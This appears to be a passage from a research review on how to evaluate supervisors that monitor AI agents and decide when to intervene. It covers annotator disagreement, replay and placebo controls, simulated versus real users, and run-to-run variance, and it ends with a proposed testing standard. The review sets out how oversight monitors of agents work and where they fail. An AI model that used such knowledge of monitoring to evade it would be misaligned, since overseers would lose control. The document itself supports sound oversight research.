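The easiest method is to ask people where an agent needed help and then score a trigger by how well it matches their answers. This works only if people agree with each other. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three trained annotators label the same run, in which an agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. At each action, they could tell the agent to pause, consider alternatives or say what was unclear. Their instructions were to intervene only in exceptional cases.

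The annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action received a mark from all three, and only six received marks from two. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random marking. Of the 56 actions, 23 were marked by at least one annotator, and on each of those, two of the three pairs of annotators disagreed. Over all 56 actions, 27.38% of pairs disagreed. Placing the same marks at random would give 28.74%, so alpha is 1 − 27.38/28.74, or 0.047. The usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

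Modgil then compared several automatic triggers and model judges with one annotator's labels, and all of them did poorly. GPT-5.4 mini never flagged a need for intervention. Claude had the best F1 score in the final table, 0.22 out of 1, although an earlier run of the same set-up had scored 0.545. The three annotators had marked different actions, so no judge could have matched them all.

Some of the triggers used a software model of human emotion, which raised a "frustration" score when the agent met difficulties. In all five runs that Modgil replayed, the score climbed to its maximum, and these triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil first concluded that agents under difficulty show no sign of recovery, but withdrew that explanation in an erratum in the second version and attributed the result to a fault in the emotion model's setup. The score should have faded with time, but the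 replays never advanced the clock, and none of the eight rules that updated the score could lower it. The erratum does not affect the annotators' results, which did not involve the emotion model.

The annotators' results depend on a single run, and the alpha of 0.047 is imprecise. If the third annotator had moved three marks to the three actions that the other two both chose, alpha would have been about 0.30, which is still poor. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so help could have saved steps but was not necessary for a correct patch.

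### Why other annotators agreed

Annotators agreed much more in Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of failed repairs. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs of annotators, ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 for the type of failure and for the step where the decisive failure emerged.

Hindsight probably explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues' annotators knew a tool had failed and could see the test results, so they were looking for the cause. Modgil's annotators had to judge how useful an interruption would be in a run with no final failure to explain.

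Modgil's annotators also had less preparation than those in the 2025 study. In that study, two annotators first spent about 100 person-hours on 50 runs to define the types of failure. Four annotators, each with at least five years of relevant experience, then spent about 620 person-hours on 150 issues and could propose changes to the definitions as they worked. One of Modgil's annotators misunderstood the task at first and marked 53 of the 56 actions, so Modgil clarified the instructions and collected those labels again.

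Sample size makes Modgil's figure imprecise but is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects of hindsight and training. A better test would give equally trained annotators the same runs and show some only the prefixes and others the finished logs.

People can also disagree about which mistake was decisive when they review a run afterward. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs in which earlier annotators had marked the decisive mistake, and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes, so no single step could be identified as the decisive one.

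Even labels that people agree on may not identify where help would work. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), 13 models diagnosed 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of runs, the highest share, but ranked eighth when models were scored on whether their corrections led to success. The success scores were too close for the exact ranks to mean much. Labels can also reward a crude shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step matches 67% to 96% of the labels in existing collections.

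### Editing a step and running again

Ma and colleagues' own method, DoVer, tests a diagnosis by acting on it:

1. A model divides the log of a failed run into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. It names a suspected mistake in each attempt.
3. It rewrites the plan or instruction at that step.
4. The software restores the state from just before the step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

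A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two continuations but still make little progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the instruction. On three sets of tasks that mostly involved finding information on the web, 15% to 35% of diagnoses were validated, 14% to 24% were refuted and 29% to 67% were inconclusive.

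In one case, the model attributed a failure to a browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The diagnosis was refuted when the agent followed an instruction to open the file and still failed, a check that a human label does not provide.

The validated cases are less convincing because the main results include no reruns with the step left unedited. Agents sometimes recover by luck. If they had a 28% chance of doing so from a given step, about 19% of edits that had no effect would still succeed in at least two of three tries and count as validated.

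Canale and Soulis include the missing control, which they call a placebo. They replace one action, let the agent continue five times, and subtract the success rate of five continuations that repeat the original action. The placebo has to start at the same step as the correction because the success rate depends on the restart step. When they restarted failed runs with no correction, 27.7% of continuations from random steps succeeded, compared with only 3.5% from just before the first irreversible action, such as a refund. In one run, a correction by Gemini 3.8 Flash made things worse by changing the amount of a refund at step 42. None of the five continuations with the new amount succeeded, while three of the five with the original amount did.

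*ReplayRCA* also tests how hindsight affects model supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it corrected runs that it knew had failed, but by 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live without knowing the outcome. During live runs, it often stepped in too early and made the agent read a document or record, which left the agent free to make its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two settings, so a good score on finished logs does not reliably predict how well a model supervises live runs. In both settings, the supervisor could only replace an action, so the experiment did not test written advice.

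In *LoopArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested written instructions on coding agents. At each of 160 decision points, they ran four instructions from the same saved state. They kept a decision point only if the same instruction won under both test schedules. This shows which of the four instructions works best, but not whether the agent would have done better without one.

A saved state is never a complete copy. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares branches of coding-agent runs, saves the files and the history the agent can see, but not the programs that were running. The researchers also can't control the model's random choices, so comparing a single pair of branches can lead to the wrong conclusion.

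### Changes at nine points in a run

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used branching to study timing. Their benchmark changes a coding task or its environment while an agent is working. For example, a collaborator might edit the code, or the user might correct the agent or revise the goal.

The moments were chosen by spacing nine points evenly through the actions in a reference solution that come before the first one that depends on the change. If there are 20 such actions, the change arrives after action 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18. The agent being tested follows its own path, so at action 10 it may be ahead of or behind where the reference solution was.

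At each point, the software saves the run and continues it twice, once with the change and once without. Each continuation has a new limit of one million tokens, so a late change does not leave the agent with fewer tokens. Across 120 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of continuations without a change and 24.79% with one.

The effect of timing varied between agents. Huang and colleagues gave credit if both continuations succeeded or if the agent had finished before the change arrived. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.05 points lower at the last three positions than at the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 15.43 points lower. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 2.97 points higher, but its overall score was only 5.3%, so the difference could easily be luck. A rule about when to interrupt may therefore need retesting for each new agent.

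*SWE-Shift* changes what the agent must do or the conditions it works in. Advice about the calendar bug would leave the task as it was, so these results do not measure the harm of interrupting an agent with advice. A side experiment on five systems is more relevant to supervisors. Telling the agent about the change, giving it a fresh view of the current state and removing the earlier dialogue together raised the score by 6.0 to 8.7 points. Of the three measures, removing the dialogue helped most in four of the five systems, which supports the idea that old reasoning can hinder an agent.

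### When a model plays the person

Most tests of agents that ask questions or pause replace the human with a language model or a tool that already has the answers, so they estimate how much an agent gains from an unusually well-informed and patient person.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators volunteered more information and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding.

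The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that on similar retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, which is more than many of the gains reported for supervisors.

In coding, simulated users can sound convincing. For *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of sessions and tried to identify the one with the real user. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), simulated follow-up messages contained everything the real developer had asked for in 59.65% of cases, part of it in 29.82% and none of it in 10.53%. That comparison includes only the 171 of 210 cases where both the developer and the simulator wrote something substantial.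 It leaves out cases where only one of them did, which matter most for studying when people step in.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents. The *SWE-Together* simulator relies on the real user's messages, so it often had no suitable message when a new agent took a different path. In 96.1% of replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. A simulator can therefore pass for a developer but still poorly predict when a developer would interrupt.

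Kim and colleagues built their own simulator from each user's goals and the conditions under which the user raised them. It was too passive in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work that the real user never requested. Sixteen users read replies from simulations of themselves and marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. The simulator reads every command and its output, while a developer might skim, so it cannot show how much attention supervision takes or what a tired person would miss.

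### Randomised tests with real users

A randomised test in production doesn't require a simulated person. Nanda and colleagues describe how Meta turned on its supervisor, Wink, for a random half of its live traffic. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so if their results differ by enough, the supervisor probably caused the difference, even though nobody knows how any one session would have gone otherwise.

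The average reveals little about which interventions were useful. Researchers can learn more by running the supervisor on both halves but withholding its advice from one, as Meta did in a smaller experiment. They can then compare only the sessions in which the supervisor raised an alarm. They should start the comparison at the first alarm in each session, because any advice changes what happens afterwards.

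### Repeats and an equal budget

Paired runs are the most common test and the easiest to misread, because two runs can differ even when nothing has been changed between them. In repeated experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, identical runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and setting the model's randomness to zero did not make the results repeatable. Over five attempts at each task, one agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 27% of tasks, and a weaker agent did so for about 37%.

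These mixed results can make a useless supervisor look effective. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and fails about 50. If a researcher then adds a supervisor that does nothing and reruns only the failed tasks, the agent will solve about 25 of them, and the supervisor will seem to have turned half of the failures into successes. Rerunning all 100 tasks would also show about 25 successes turning into failures. HiSentinel's paired runs included tasks the agent had solved alone, but covered only 50 tasks.

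Small effects take many repeated runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate of about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain rises to about 36 for a 1-point gain. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends that teams run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before using a supervisor. With a single run in each condition, chance alone would typically move the difference between them by 5 to 7 points, so the pilot could reveal serious harm but could not confirm a gain of a few points.

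A fair control also needs the same total budget as the supervised agent, because the tokens a supervisor uses could instead go to a stronger agent, a longer run or a second attempt. If the control is a second attempt, it needs a way to choose between the two patches without seeing the hidden tests. The share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in several attempts overstates what extra attempts would achieve in practice, because it assumes that a correct patch is always chosen when there is one.

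A second kind of control can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the interruption. In *LoopArena*, Wang and colleagues compared agents advised by a supervisor model with agents left alone and agents given a fixed message that restated the goal at every review. They ran each condition three times per task. If the fixed message works as well as a model's advice, the agent needs only a reminder.

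### A minimum standard

A convincing test of an intervention policy should meet these conditions:

1. The researchers fix the policy beforehand, and the supervisor sees only the prefix.
2. The test includes runs that would succeed alone, and the results report successes lost as well as failures rescued.
3. The agent also runs without help on the same tasks or from the same states, with several repeats in each condition.
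4. A control gets the same total budget, including whatever the supervisor uses.
5. Tests or reviewers that the supervisor cannot consult decide if the result is correct.
6. Real people take part if the claim is about people.

The table applies the last five conditions to some of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Runs that would succeed | Repeats without help | Equal budget | Independent check | Real people |
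|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, restarts | Yes | Yes, from recordings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues, full tasks in *LoopArena* | Yes | Yes, three per task | No, but total cost reported | Yes | No |
| Canale and Soulis, live supervision | Yes | Yes, five per state | No | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, HiSentinel | Yes | No, one run per task | No | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues, DoVer | No | No | No | Yes | No |
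| Liu and colleagues, Expert-Executor | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nanda and colleagues, Wink in production | Yes | Yes, many random sessions | No | No | Yes |

The restart replay meets the most conditions, but it did not test any advice. Wink's test is the only one in the table with real users, but it did not check their code.

Liang and colleagues' 2020 experiment is a useful model for filling this gap, although it involved no agent. Separate groups of students worked on the same bugs with and without help. A modern version could have developers supervise repair agents, with alarms switched on for a random half of the bugs. Every developer would have the same amount of time, and reviewers would judge the patches without knowing which bugs had alarms.
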